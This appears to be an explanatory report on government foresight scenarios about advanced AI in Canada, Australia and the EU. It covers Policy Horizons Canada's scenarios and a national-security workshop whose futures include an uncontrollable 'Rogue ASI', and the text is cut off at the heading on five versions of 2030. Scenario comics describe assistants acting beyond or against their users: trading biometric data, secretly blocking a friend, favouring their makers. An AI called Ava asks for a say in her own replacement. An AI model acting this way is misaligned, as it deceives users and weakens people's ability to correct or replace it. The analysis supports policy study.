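# Government foresight scenarios of advanced AI in Canada, Australia and the European Union

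## What government foresight units do and how to judge their influence

Strategic foresight is structured work on several possible futures, which officials do to inform current decisions, not to make predictions. The governments of Canada and Australia and the institutions of the European Union employ people for this work, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of their regular subjects. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, lists AI among its four current areas of work (*Policy Horizons work*). Australian officials chose AI in public services as the topic of their first Long-term Insights Briefing in 2023. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has published a foresight report in most years since 2020.

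It is easy to confuse two questions about foresight units: whether they describe more capable AI, or worse outcomes from it, than their governments plan for, and whether anyone in government acted on what they wrote. The answers can differ because a far-sighted unit may have no readers, while a rather ordinary paper can shape a decision.

### From early signs to tested policies

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, is one of the fullest public handbooks on foresight. In it, foresight work begins with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that could matter later. For AI, such a sign might be a small firm that lets software negotiate with its suppliers unsupervised. *Module 1* of Policy Horizons Canada's training manual explains that scanning looks for such small signs because most organisations already watch likely,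 high-impact developments and discount those whose probability seems low or unknown. A Policy Horizons study takes 2 to 12 months, half of it spent on scanning and interviews.

GO-Science then has participants place each driver (a force that is changing the policy area) on a chart with two scales, how much it matters and how certain its outcome is. Officials should act at once on drivers that are important and certain. Those that are important but uncertain, which GO-Science calls critical uncertainties, are used to build scenarios, each an internally consistent description of one possible future.

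In the most common technique, the group starts with ten or more critical uncertainties and defines each as a range between two opposite outcomes. It then picks two that are independent of each other and uses them as the axes of a grid. Each of the four quadrants is a possible future, and the group describes how people in it work, what they buy and whom they trust. GO-Science recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally 10 to 20. It also warns against giving the nicest name to the future the group prefers.

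Before any scanning, staff at Policy Horizons Canada collect the assumptions that officials commonly hold about an issue and set them aside. They map the system around the issue, build scenarios from standard patterns of change, and then test the assumptions against those scenarios. *Module 6 Scenarios and Results* (2018) allows a group to find an assumption credible in most scenarios or vulnerable in some, or to decide that it needs more information. Policy Horizons considers a short list of assumptions a good way to reach senior managers, who have no time for a 50-page report.

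GO-Science tests policies more directly, in what it calls policy stress-testing. Each group takes one scenario, treats it as true, and judges whether a policy would be robust, redundant or in need of modification. Participants may not change the scenario to make the policy work. The exercise takes about two hours, and GO-Science describes a single workshop as "rough and ready".

### A small example with AI

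Foresight exercises on AI need terms for how capable the AI is. *General-purpose AI* can do many different kinds of task but need not match humans at all of them. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an example, and they learn from very large amounts of text. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) far exceeds humans at most or all of them. The wording in each government document matters because "most" and "cognitive" are open to interpretation, and two careful officials could disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

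*Controllability*, a separate property, is how reliably people can make an AI system do what they intend. Even a weak chatbot has low controllability if it invents facts.

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system decide claims but requires a human official to approve every refusal before it takes effect. The agency wants to know whether this rule will still make sense in 2036. It picks capability and controllability as its two uncertainties.

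| Future in 2036 | What the agency finds | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI, high controllability | The system makes occasional slips, and officials can spot them in the file | Robust |
| General-purpose AI, low controllability | The system invents grounds for some refusals and pays some claims it should refuse; officials catch a few of the bad refusals and never see the bad payments | Modify: check a sample of approvals too |
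| AGI, high controllability | The system applies the rules more accurately than the officials do, so their approval adds delay and corrects almost nothing | Redundant as a check on errors |
| AGI, low controllability | The system can write a convincing case for any decision, and officials see only the file it prepared | Modify: give officials evidence the system has not handled, and a way to switch it off |

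The rule works as written in one of the four futures. Giving the officials independent evidence would help in both low-controllability futures and do little harm in the other two, so the agency could start now. Dropping human approval makes sense in only one future, so it belongs in a contingency plan. The participants can agree on all this even if they disagree completely about whether AGI will exist by 2036.

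The example also has the usual weaknesses of the method. GO-Science wants the axes to be independent, but these two may not be. If more capable systems are harder to control, the future with obedient AGI is less plausible than its equal share of the table suggests. The axes also limit what participants think about, so nobody in this workshop would ask what happens if a foreign supplier withdraws the system.

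### How a scenario differs from a forecast and from a strategy

A *forecast* gives the probability or timing of an event in a form that someone can later score. A *formal strategy* is a policy document that a government adopts, with aims, measures and usually funding. A scenario about the same benefits agency could include the sentence "In 2036 the agency no longer hires caseworkers." A forecast would be "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2036 the agency will employ fewer than half its present caseworkers." A strategy could include the commitment "The agency will retrain 2,000 caseworkers by 2029", which auditors can later check.

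Scenario writers usually leave out probabilities, for several reasons. Forecasters mostly extrapolate from past data, and Policy Horizons cautions that this is less reliable when the underlying system is changing. A detailed scenario is also almost certain to be wrong in some details. GO-Science expects that no single scenario will come true but that parts of several probably will, which is hard to express as a useful probability. Finally, if one scenario were labelled 60% likely, many officials would plan for that one and ignore the rest, including the unlikely and dangerous future the exercise may have been meant to show them.

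Without probabilities, an official with a limited budget cannot tell how much to spend on each of four scenarios, and nobody can later hold the authors to account for poor judgement. This matters more for AI than for many topics, because the same scenarios are compatible with a 2% or a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and a government should behave quite differently depending on which it believes.

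Civil servants who write scenarios must describe futures in which current policy has failed, and disclaimers make these easier to publish by separating them from the government's position. Policy Horizons stated in a report on COVID-19 that the content did not represent the views of the Government of Canada. The *Long-term insights report* on human services from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) likewise notes that such reports "are not government policy". A scenario in which people lose control of AI is therefore not evidence that a government expects this to happen.

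Some texts mix the types. The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) is partly foresight and partly a statement of what the Commission wants. It looks to 2040 and beyond, but it also lists eight areas for action, including EU leadership on global guardrails for high-impact technologies.

### Who does the work, and for whom

Policy Horizons Canada reports through the deputy minister (the top civil servant) of Employment and Social Development Canada to the minister responsible for employment, according to its *About Us* page. A steering committee of mostly deputy ministers oversees it, and the head of Canada's signals-intelligence agency is a member. The people who run departments can therefore easily hear about its work, but they have no duty to follow it. Policy Horizons does not publish commentary on the government's policy decisions.

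The Privy Council Office, which supplies a co-chair for that committee, is much closer to the government's decision-makers. Its *Raison d'être, mandate and role* (2019) describes the office as advising the Prime Minister and Cabinet, coordinating policy and keeping the Cabinet process running. The Clerk of the Privy Council, who leads the office, also heads the public service. The office's foresight papers are still only advice, since ministers make the decisions.

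In Australia the equivalent department is PM&C, which supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It wrote the 2023 AI briefing as a pilot, and a 2024 law then made the series permanent. As the Australian Public Service Commission's *Long-term Insights Briefings* explains, the Secretaries Board, which brings together the heads of departments, must commission at least one briefing each financial year. Each briefing goes to the Public Service Minister and then to both houses of Parliament. So Australian law obliges officials to produce foresight, which is unusual, but it does not oblige ministers to respond. PM&C also makes no recommendations in the AI briefing itself, *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?*

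CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has more independence. Its Board answers to the government and must obey written directions from the minister, but CSIRO's *Board Charter* (2026) records no such directions in force and bars the Board from altering scientific findings. CSIRO is less free to choose its subjects. In a *Statement of Expectations* dated October 2025, the minister, Tim Ayres, told CSIRO to prioritise research that would help Australia lead in AI technology and adoption, and asked for early consultation on significant public documents. CSIRO's technology reports are non-binding expert advice.

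At the European Commission, the Secretariat-General coordinates foresight work and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, supplies methods and expertise, according to the Commission's *Strategic foresight* page. The Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport is politically responsible for this work. The Commission itself adopts the Strategic Foresight Reports, so they carry more political weight than a research study, but they have no legal force. According to the Joint Research Centre's *What is strategic foresight?*, the reports inform the Commission's work programmes, which list its planned initiatives.

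The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS) is a network of nine EU institutions and bodies, including the Parliament and the Commission. EIPA, a training institute for public officials, also lists the Council and the European Investment Bank as members. A steering group of the members' senior officials runs ESPAS, with no single minister or commissioner in charge. It produces a report on global trends every five years, and the next is due in early 2029. ESPAS's *The Global Future* (2021) describes the network as cooperation "at administrative level", and its papers do not commit any of the nine members.

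### Comparing scenarios with strategy

None of these texts is binding, so the useful comparison is with documents that commit a government to action, or at least to spending. Focusing on four features keeps the comparison manageable.

- **Highest capability considered.** This is the most capable AI that a document describes: a chatbot, an agent that carries out long tasks by itself, AGI or ASI.
- **Time horizon.** A scenario set for 2040 and a strategy with five years of funding can differ on capability simply because of their dates. That excuse is weaker when the strategy includes things that will outlast the funding, such as data centres or laws.
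- **Loss of control.** The question is whether the authors describe people becoming unable to correct or stop an AI system. Bias, fraud and ordinary errors do not count.
- **Measures proposed.** Many foresight units avoid recommendations on purpose, as PM&C does, so a blank here is no failing. It does mean that a strategy's authors had nothing ready-made to adopt.

A strategy can differ from a foresight report without being at fault, because ministers may have read about ASI and decided that other things deserved the money. The gap is worrying if nobody in government considered the question, and only evidence about the report's influence can help show whether anyone did.

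### Grading influence

Foresight work can have three levels of influence. The weakest is *citation*, where a later policy document cites the work. Next is *use in a process*, where officials worked with it, for example in a stress-testing workshop or a briefing for a committee. The strongest is a *changed decision*, which requires some record that officials intended one thing but did another because of the foresight work.

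The EU shows why formal procedures need to be graded carefully. The European Commission added foresight to its better regulation guidelines in 2021, according to a briefing for the European Parliament's research service (Anghel, 2024). The Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2023) includes a tool on foresight for impact assessments, the studies that accompany major proposals. But many of the toolbox's tools are advisory, and the Commission tells its staff to use them selectively. The tool is therefore evidence that foresight has a place in the process, but evidence of its use would have to come from a particular impact assessment in which officials applied it.

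A missing citation is weak evidence that foresight had no effect. GO-Science expects benefits such as new ideas and bad ideas avoided, and acknowledges that it is hard to prove the connection afterwards. A policy that officials dropped after a workshop leaves little trace in the published strategy. A deputy minister may take an idea from a steering committee into a confidential Cabinet discussion and forget within a year where it came from. Such cases are more accurately described as "no public evidence of influence" than as "no influence".

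Similar wording is poor evidence that foresight influenced policy. *Strategic foresight as a beacon for the new EU industrial policy* (2024), an article in the *European Law Journal*, credits foresight with helping to spread the concepts of "resilience" and "open strategic autonomy" into the EU's industrial strategy. Part of its case concerns new structures for participation inside and outside the Commission, the kind of mechanism that would support a claim of influence. The shared vocabulary is less persuasive. The Commission published questions and answers with the first Strategic Foresight Report in September 2020, which EUbusiness reprinted as *First annual Strategic Foresight Report* (2020). They treated open strategic autonomy as an existing goal that foresight would serve, and attributed the new importance of resilience to the COVID-19 crisis. Foresight staff and strategy staff may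 have picked up the same words from the same events.

Influence is harder to judge in AI policy because officials everywhere read the same laboratory announcements and newspapers. If a foresight paper and a later strategy both warn about "AI agents", that is weak evidence that the paper influenced the strategy. An unusual classification or figure that appears in both would be better evidence. An account from an official who worked on both documents and can explain what changed between drafts would be better still.

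## Policy Horizons Canada's disruption survey and AI scenarios

In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada published a survey in which several hundred people rated AI alongside other possible shocks to the country. A year later it began publishing work from a separate project on AI, which led to four scenarios in February 2026. The scenarios are far more detailed than the survey's short entry on AI, but the entry is in some respects more alarming.

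### AI among 35 disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) lists 35 events and circumstances that could upset Canadian life, from unaffordable housing to world war. Analysts drew them from a literature review, interviews and workshops, and described each one in the present tense, as if it had already happened. In a survey, about 500 people inside and outside the federal government then scored each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and chose how many years away it might be, on a scale from one to "10+".

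The AI item, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", is milder than its title suggests. It describes AI developing rapidly and becoming pervasive, while society cannot keep up and few people understand where and how others are using it. In a longer commentary, Policy Horizons adds that competition between companies and between countries could reward developers for cutting corners, and that regulators could fall behind. The harms it lists include biased decisions, invasions of privacy, manipulation through AI-generated content, and pressure on energy and water. It also warns that AI could exploit weak points in critical infrastructure and put essential services at risk. It is unclear whether the AI would do this for a human attacker or by itself, though nothing else in the entry suggests that it would act by itself.

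"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth overall and tenth for likelihood, but was not in the top ten for impact. On average, respondents expected it in about six years, or around 2030. The top-ranked disruption, "People cannot tell what is true and what is not", is also partly about AI because AI-generated content is one of its causes. Respondents expected this disruption in three years.

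AI ranked sixth overall despite ranking tenth for likelihood and lower for impact. The overall ranking combines the two scales, and only four disruptions made the top ten on both, which left room for items that were fairly strong on each. World war ranked first for impact but missed the overall top ten, presumably because respondents thought it unlikely. Respondents expected ten other disruptions, including the collapse of health care and a civil war in the United States, to do more damage than AI, so an official who sees only the overall rank could overestimate how harmful they thought AI would be.

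Averages also hide disagreement. If half the respondents gave AI an impact of 5 and the other half gave it a 1, the average would be 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. This could easily have happened with a title like "runs wild", because some people may have pictured spam and others a machine takeover. Averaging causes a similar problem with the timing. Policy Horizons notes that respondents expected none of the 35 disruptions within two years and none in ten years or more. But an average can only reach the top of a scale if practically everyone picks the top answer, so mixed opinions will nearly always produce a date in the middle. "Six years" could mean broad agreement on 2030, or it could mean that some respondents thought AI was already running wild and others thought it was a long way off.

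The survey is best read as a record of what people around federal policy worried about in 2024, since the respondents were stakeholders, colleagues and foresight experts. They were clearly thinking about AI, which Policy Horizons had presented to them as a problem for society, in the same group of disruptions as food scarcity and a crisis among men. The scores are not forecasts, because a likelihood of 3 out of 5 has no agreed meaning as a probability and nobody in 2030 will be able to settle whether society has "kept up".

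The survey also asked which disruptions would make others more likely. From the answers, Policy Horizons linked AI with five other disruptions in the top ten, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and the breakdown of democratic systems, and described a "perfect storm" in which the six reinforce each other. It concluded that these links make each one more probable. That is doubtful, because respondents who gave AI a high likelihood may already have had cyberattacks and disinformation in mind. If so, raising the probabilities because of the links would count the same worry twice.

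Finally, the analysts picked eight disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the survey results suggested. They reasoned that people sometimes think a high-impact event is improbable just because it is hard to imagine. AI is not on this list, which is unsurprising because it was already in the top ten. However, none of the 35 disruptions involved AGI or people losing control of AI, so respondents could not give their views on either.

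### Twenty insights about AI

Policy Horizons had already published a short brief, *The future of generative AI* (2023), on what the five years after the launch of ChatGPT might bring. The larger project began in February 2025 with *Foresight on AI*, which contains ten "insights", each a few pages long. The series later grew to twenty. The analysts reviewed the literature, talked to officials and interviewed AI experts. They adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is broad enough to cover anything from a spam filter to a superintelligence.

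Each insight presents evidence about the present, possible futures, and implications. Policy Horizons aims to challenge assumptions that officials might otherwise build into policy. In the sixth insight, for example, it points out that Phi-3, a 2024 model with 3.8 billion parameters (the values that a model adjusts during training), performed about as well as GPT-3.5, a 2022 model with 175 billion. If models keep shrinking like this, people will be able to run capable ones on a laptop or phone without any authority knowing, and rules that cover only large models, on the assumption that those are the dangerous ones, will miss them.

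The first ten insights are mostly about trust, bias, privacy and the internet. The fifth, on using AI to predict what individuals will do, describes the gravest harm that has already happened. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families. More than 3,000 children were removed from their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The second insight, on security, describes the greatest future danger, in which small groups use AI to write evolving malware, direct swarms of cheap drones or help print parts for nuclear weapons.

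Several of Policy Horizons Canada's later insights consider more distant possibilities. *AI and neurotechnology* (2025) suggests that products which turn thoughts into text without surgery could be on sale within ten years. *AI could accelerate the development and deployment of robots* (2025) covers humanoid robots that learn a new job from an explanation and a demonstration. Its evidence includes a bathroom-cleaning robot that a business can rent for US$1,000 a month, or about $5.68 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage. *AI could delay the green transition* (2025) warns that more efficient AI might use more energy in total, because it would be cheap enough to put into many more devices.

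None of these three insights mentions AGI or describes people losing control of AI. Neither do the insights on agents and reliability, though both come closer. Policy Horizons Canada's twelfth insight, *AI could become more reliable and transparent*, explains that neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, are hard to understand and control because even experts cannot follow their calculations. Its examples are harmful content and decisions that secretly depend on race or gender. It adds that organisations may check AI less as it becomes more reliable, and may then miss the mistakes that remain.

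The February 2025 report mentions extinction once, in the insight on trust, where Policy Horizons says that stories about AI as an "extinction-level threat" could make people mistrust the technology. It does not discuss whether the stories might be true.

### How one insight gets from evidence to implications

Policy Horizons Canada's thirteenth insight, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), is a good example of the method. It defines an AI agent as a program that takes a goal from a person in ordinary language and, if necessary, sets itself smaller tasks to reach it.

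The scenarios begin with the limits of digital assistants in 2024. Siri and Alexa could do only what their makers had programmed, and most people used them for things like checking the weather. An assistant could work with another company's app only if that company had built a connection for it. ChatGPT could turn a meal plan into a shopping list on Instacart, but the user still had to buy the food.

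The analysts are interested in models that companies such as Apple and OpenAI were developing to read a screen and operate it as a person does. An agent that can do this needs no special connection to the apps it uses. Someone could ask it to get them home and order a pizza, and it would open a ride-hailing app and then a food delivery app, even if neither company had planned for agents.

The analysts then imagine a series of more capable agents. One arranges a dinner by comparing calendars with a friend's agent, booking the restaurant and sending a car. Others do the accounts, deal with suppliers and file taxes. The most capable agent runs a whole business while the owner collects the profits.

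If AI agents do the shopping, advertisers will try to influence the agents. Brokers, caseworkers and other go-betweens could lose their jobs. An agent might also do something its user never authorised, or make the wrong choice in an emergency, such as ordering bandages instead of calling an ambulance. It might then be hard to establish who was responsible. Criminals could hide behind chains of "shell agents", much as they now hide behind shell companies.

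The argument that agents will progress from reading screens to shopping is strong, because the analysts identify both the obstacle (missing connections between apps) and the technology that removes it. The step to a business that runs itself is less well supported. It would need an agent that stays reliable over months and copes with unforeseen problems, and the analysts offer no evidence on how quickly agents were improving at that. They also give no dates, so a reader cannot tell which of these agents might arrive in two years and which in twenty.

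The insight ends with a short story about an office worker, Anju, whose assistant, Artemis, has answered five of her seven overnight emails and drafted a reply to another. Anju enjoys this but feels guilty about how easy her work has become, and decides to talk to Artemis about it. The story is believable but much tamer than the implications listed before it, since Artemis makes no mistakes and no one loses a job.

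### The four scenarios of 2026

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI: Scenarios for an AI-enabled World* combines the twenty insights into four futures. Each has about a page of short statements, some comics, stories or invented documents, and a list of policy implications. The scenarios include no probabilities or recommendations.

In *AI everywhere all at once*, AI is built into homes, workplaces and public spaces, and it makes decisions about people almost anywhere they go. Many have accepted the end of privacy. The scenario includes a school's online dashboard for the mother of an 11-year-old boy. More than 20 cameras and sensors watch the pupils. The school has sent her 463 messages, and she has dealt with 12 of 278 requests for follow-up. The latest message reports that her son has just taken a 14-minute bathroom break, his third of the day. He fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates,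 and the system links this to lower grades and offers remedies. Policy Horizons suggests that companies could sell and analyse such records, which might affect a child's access to jobs, credit or insurance years later. Privacy could become a subscription that many people cannot afford, and personal agents could quietly favour the companies that make them over the people who use them.

*Wired for connection* describes a future in which people let AI agents handle their social lives and it is normal to have an AI as a friend, therapist or lover. In one story, Mika tells her new wife, Robin, that she has been with an AI called Ava for three years. The couple see a counsellor and agree to a relationship contract with Ava. Later Robin suggests upgrading Ava to a more advanced model. Mika is horrified, and Ava asks whether she should have a say in being replaced. The implications include fewer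 marriages, weaker social skills and new openings for fraud and emotional manipulation, but agents could also warn people about abusive partners and help those who struggle with social situations or language barriers.

The third scenario, *Algorithms in the shadows*, is the most harmful. Organisations have rushed to adopt cheap, biased and unreliable AI, and people harmed by its mistakes cannot find out who is responsible. In a comic, a woman with good credit and a steady job has applied for 22 apartments and been instantly rejected each time. Her current landlord uses a system that shares data about tenants with other landlords. It has marked her down because her brother comes over to look after her son when she works nights, and because it treated the child's toys as a sign of an undeclared tenant. The screen that rejects her has an "Override" button, but no one presses it. Policy Horizons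 suggests that one notorious failure could damage trust in AI as Chernobyl damaged trust in nuclear power, that appeals against AI decisions could clog the courts, and that institutions might keep bad systems because they have spent so much on them.

In *Automation's ripples and riptides*, AI changes most jobs without fully automating them, and companies adopt it, abandon it and adopt it again. A harassed manager named Rain phones Makenna, whom the company laid off before it introduced a new AI system. The system is working badly, and Rain asks her to come back. Makenna declines because she is already running her own business, which AI made affordable. The most useful implication for a government is probably that AI might do little to improve Canada's weak productivity. If a person must review everything a system produces, the work can go no faster than the reviewer, and a grant agency could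 lose more time to thousands of misleading AI-written applications than it saves by using AI itself.

Two of the illustrations have dates, both in early 2035. One shows a railway station through smart glasses. The departures board is out of service, and a sign tells travellers to ask their AI assistant or a robot. The other is a letter in which an insurer refunds $8,634.74 to a customer its AI had overcharged. The scenarios themselves give no year, so these dates are the best guide to their time horizon. They suggest about nine years, just short of the 10 to 20 that GO-Science generally recommends.

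### What changes between the scenarios

These four scenarios could all happen at once, unlike scenarios built on a grid, where each future excludes the others. On the same day, one person could get a message about a fidgeting son, lose an apartment because of a landlord's software and have to correct an AI system's mistakes. The scenarios differ mainly in the part of life they cover.

| Scenario | Part of life | Most capable AI in it | Main harms |
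|---|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere all at once | Public places, school and home | Personal agents, and systems that predict behaviour | Loss of privacy, strain on energy and water |
| Wired for connection | Relationships | Agents and humanoid robots with personalities | Manipulation, isolation, weaker social skills |
| Algorithms in the shadows | Dealings with institutions | Agents and decision systems that often fail | Discrimination and injury without redress |
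| Automation's ripples and riptides | Work | Agents that manage teams, and robots | Lower wages, burnout, dependence on a few companies |

AI's reliability also varies. It works smoothly in the first two scenarios, badly in the third and unevenly in the fourth, but its capability hardly changes. The most capable AI in any of them is general-purpose AI, an agent that can manage a team or run someone's social life. No scenario includes AGI or superintelligence. There is also no conflict between countries over AI, although the 2024 survey entry mentioned geopolitical competition and the February 2025 report had an insight on security. The scenarios touch on these subjects only in a line about AI as a weapon for "bad actors" and another about frequent cyberattacks.

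The benefits agency from the earlier example could learn a fair amount from this set. *Algorithms in the shadows* would show it that officials may approve bad refusals without noticing, and *Automation's ripples and riptides* would show it that human approval could become a bottleneck. However, nothing in the set would require it to consider the two AGI futures, which led to the most radical changes to its rule.

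### Should one of the scenarios have included AGI?

There are good reasons to keep AGI out of the scenarios. Policy Horizons wrote them for officials who introduce AI or make policy about it, and most of these officials work in ordinary departments. An official in employment policy can act on retraining or AI in hiring, but has no say in whether an American company builds a superintelligence. The implications come under headings such as privacy, health and employment, so officials can go straight to their own field, and they can use the material without first agreeing on whether AGI is possible. The scenes are also familiar, since nearly everyone has dealt with a landlord or an insurer. The Dutch scandal shows that even quite simple AI can ruin families and bring down a government.

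Division of labour may also be a factor, since Policy Horizons staff helped to facilitate a separate workshop on AI and national security for the Privy Council Office. A scenario about superintelligence might also have drawn most of the attention away from the other three.

The case against leaving out AGI is that horizon scanning is supposed to catch what organisations neglect. Policy Horizons used the same reasoning in the 2024 report to draw attention to disruptions that survey respondents had underrated, and AGI is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Political caution does not easily explain its absence, because Policy Horizons was willing to publish "Civil war erupts in the United States" as a possible disruption.

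Leaving out AGI also affects Policy Horizons' conclusions about ordinary matters such as work. *Automation's ripples and riptides* suggests that more jobs may consist of reviewing AI's work, so employers may prize critical thinking. That follows only if AI keeps making mistakes that people can catch. If AI became better than people at finding its own errors, the reviewing jobs would disappear, and workers who had retrained for them would have to start again. Departments that plan education or pensions decades ahead therefore rely on an assumption about AI's capabilities, even if they have no interest in AGI.

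The scenario also comes close to the subject of control. In one comic, a father asks his assistant to order a pizza and look for a coupon, and learns that evening that it traded his biometric data for the coupon. In another, a student complains about a friend who posts too much, and her phone secretly blocks the friend to protect her mental health. Both assistants act on an instruction or a remark in a way the user did not want and could not see. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have much the same problem in mind, but with far more capable systems and higher stakes. Ava's question about her own replacement raises another part of the problem, since people can correct an AI system only if they are able to replace it. Policy Horizons treats this as a question about relationships, and says elsewhere in the scenario that people can change or end these relationships whenever they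 wish.

On balance, the reasons for Policy Horizons' choice justify the four scenarios it wrote, but not stopping there. It could have added a fifth in which AI does nearly all office work more reliably than people. That scenario would have been relevant to every department and would have tested the assumption the other four share, without having to be about superintelligence.

### The scenarios and AI at the end of 2026

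The AI in the scenarios already looks dated in some ways. At the end of 2026, AI agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, while methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect. In the scenarios' illustrations of 2035, agents remind people about trains and point out sales on jeans. None of the scenarios includes AI speeding up AI development, although this is one of the main reasons to expect that AI's capabilities could change a great deal by 2035. The scenarios are bolder about robots and mind-reading devices.

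The age of the evidence partly explains this. The scenarios came out in February 2026 but draw on insights whose sources are mostly from 2024 or earlier. The report of February 2025 still describes GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as the most powerful general-purpose AI. Two years matter little in a study of housing or ageing, but they are long enough for an AI capability to go from a future possibility to a product.

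AI adoption, by contrast, is still well behind what the scenarios describe. Wyonch (2026), in a June memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, reports that about 19% of Canadian businesses use AI, up from 12% a year earlier and 6% the year before that. Four in ten say AI is not relevant to what they sell, and use in manufacturing did not grow over the last year. Wyonch finds no evidence of rapid acceleration, and notes that earlier waves of technology also brought predictions of mass unemployment that did not come true. These findings fit the stop-and-start adoption in *Automation's ripples and riptides* rather well.

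*AI everywhere all at once* doesn't require adoption to accelerate. If the share of businesses using AI kept rising from 19% by six or seven percentage points a year, it would reach roughly three-quarters by 2035. These figures are a limited test of the scenario, because a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a bank that lets AI decide on loans, and they exclude people's private use. They also can't be used to predict how capable AI will be, since a few laboratories could build AGI while most Canadian businesses were still working out how to use a chatbot.

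### Evidence of use by departments

Senior officials knew about this work. In the scenario report, Policy Horizons thanks its steering committee of deputy ministers, a group of directors general responsible for strategic policy, and the Federal Foresight Network for their guidance. Officials also contributed to the research and answered the 2024 survey. This involvement gave the ideas a route into government, but it does not show that any department used them. The scenario report does not name any department that tested a policy against the scenarios or changed a decision because of them, though it would have been early for that in February 2026.

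The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI safety, cybersecurity and open scholarship* summarised the ten insights from February 2025 and called the report "much-anticipated". The observatory is a university project that follows research policy, so its summary shows that the report had readers outside the government, but not that it influenced policy. A citation in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's national artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) would be stronger evidence of influence.

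## The Privy Council Office workshop on AI and national security

On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on what more capable AI could mean for national security. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. Three of the workshop's five scenarios involved superintelligence, whereas the most capable AI in the scenarios that Policy Horizons Canada published a year later is an agent that can manage a team.

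Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota summarised the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*, which CIGI published in 2026. Cass-Beggs, a former head of strategic foresight at the OECD, runs CIGI's work on global AI risks, and da Mota worked on the same programme until October 2025. Most of the report comes from a background paper that participants received before they met, and only an appendix describes what they said at the workshop. Staff from Policy Horizons facilitated two of the discussion groups.

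The Privy Council Office's name is on the title page, but the report is not government policy. The opinions are the authors' own, and they caution that the text may not reflect the views of all attendees or their employers. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell whether a remark came from an intelligence officer or a company employee.

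A better guide to the office's own thinking is a two-page inventory of AI risks that its Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote in May 2023. The Foreign Interference Commission (2024), a public inquiry, later released it. The analysts anticipated "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" and warned that these could take governments by surprise. Most of the dangers they listed came from people, such as hostile states, extremists and criminals, using AI for disinformation, surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks. They did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

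### From 30 combinations to five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three uncertainties. The first is how capable AI will be in 2030, and they describe five paths:

- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than today.
- **Plateau:** AI improves, but then gets stuck on a few key abilities.
- **Fast:** AI improves a great deal and is heading towards AGI.
- **Accelerating:** AI reaches AGI, perhaps because AI systems do more and more of the research.
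- **Exponential:** AI reaches ASI.

They use AGI and ASI in the usual senses, and picture AGI as a remote worker who can do anything an expert can do at a computer. Their test for ASI is "vastly exceeding" human proficiency. They admit that this is vague, and suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between an insect and an adult human.

The second uncertainty is controllability, which is either high or low. The third is whether the frontier has many competitors (for example, ten or more companies with similar systems), two (such as one leading project each in the United States and China) or one with a lead that nobody can close. Five paths, two levels of control and three patterns of competition make 30 combinations.

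The two-axis grid that GO-Science recommends would have produced only four futures, too few to cover five levels of capability. The technique used here resembles what the European think tank CFG calls morphological analysis, which CFG used in its own five-scenario study. CFG also relied on expert judgement and cautions that its approach is not universally replicable. The same is true here, because a formula produced the 30 combinations but two people chose which ones to keep.

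They preferred extreme futures because these are harder to handle and officials usually neglect them. They treated the plateau and fast paths as nearly interchangeable, since a sudden breakthrough could end a plateau at any time. For AI below the level of AGI, they kept only the controllable versions, because weaker systems are easier to control and because people adopt reliable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse and more dependence. They think controllable ASI is highly unlikely in the near future, but they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

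| Path to 2030 | People can control the AI | People cannot control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | AI Stall | Not used |
| Plateau | Merged with the fast path | Not used |
| Fast | Precarious Precipice | Not used |
| Accelerating (AGI) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Exponential (ASI) | Hypercompetition (two or more ASIs); Hyperpower (one ASI) | Rogue ASI (one or more ASIs) |

The decision to skip AGI is the most debatable. It rests on the expectation that AGI would be a brief stage, because whoever had one human-level system could run many copies of it day and night, much faster than a person, and ASI would soon follow. This assumes that more and faster researchers are enough. The copies would also need chips and electricity, and some experiments take a long time no matter who runs them. *Precarious Precipice* includes a similar limit, as AI greatly speeds up AI research but the remaining problems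 also get harder. If that happened just after AGI instead of before it, governments could spend years in a world where AI can do any office job but nobody has a superintelligence. Neither the workshop nor Policy Horizons wrote a scenario about this.

The empty cells in the right-hand column are a smaller problem. The paper itself says that today's chatbots are much less reliable than simpler AI tools, and that companies and governments may knowingly adopt unreliable systems if they fear that competitors will. Policy Horizons covered this in *Algorithms in the shadows*, but its examples were landlords and insurers. A security scenario might describe an army or a power grid that depends on AI its operators do not trust. *Precarious Precipice* mentions accidents of this kind, but only as one danger among many.

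### Five versions of 2030

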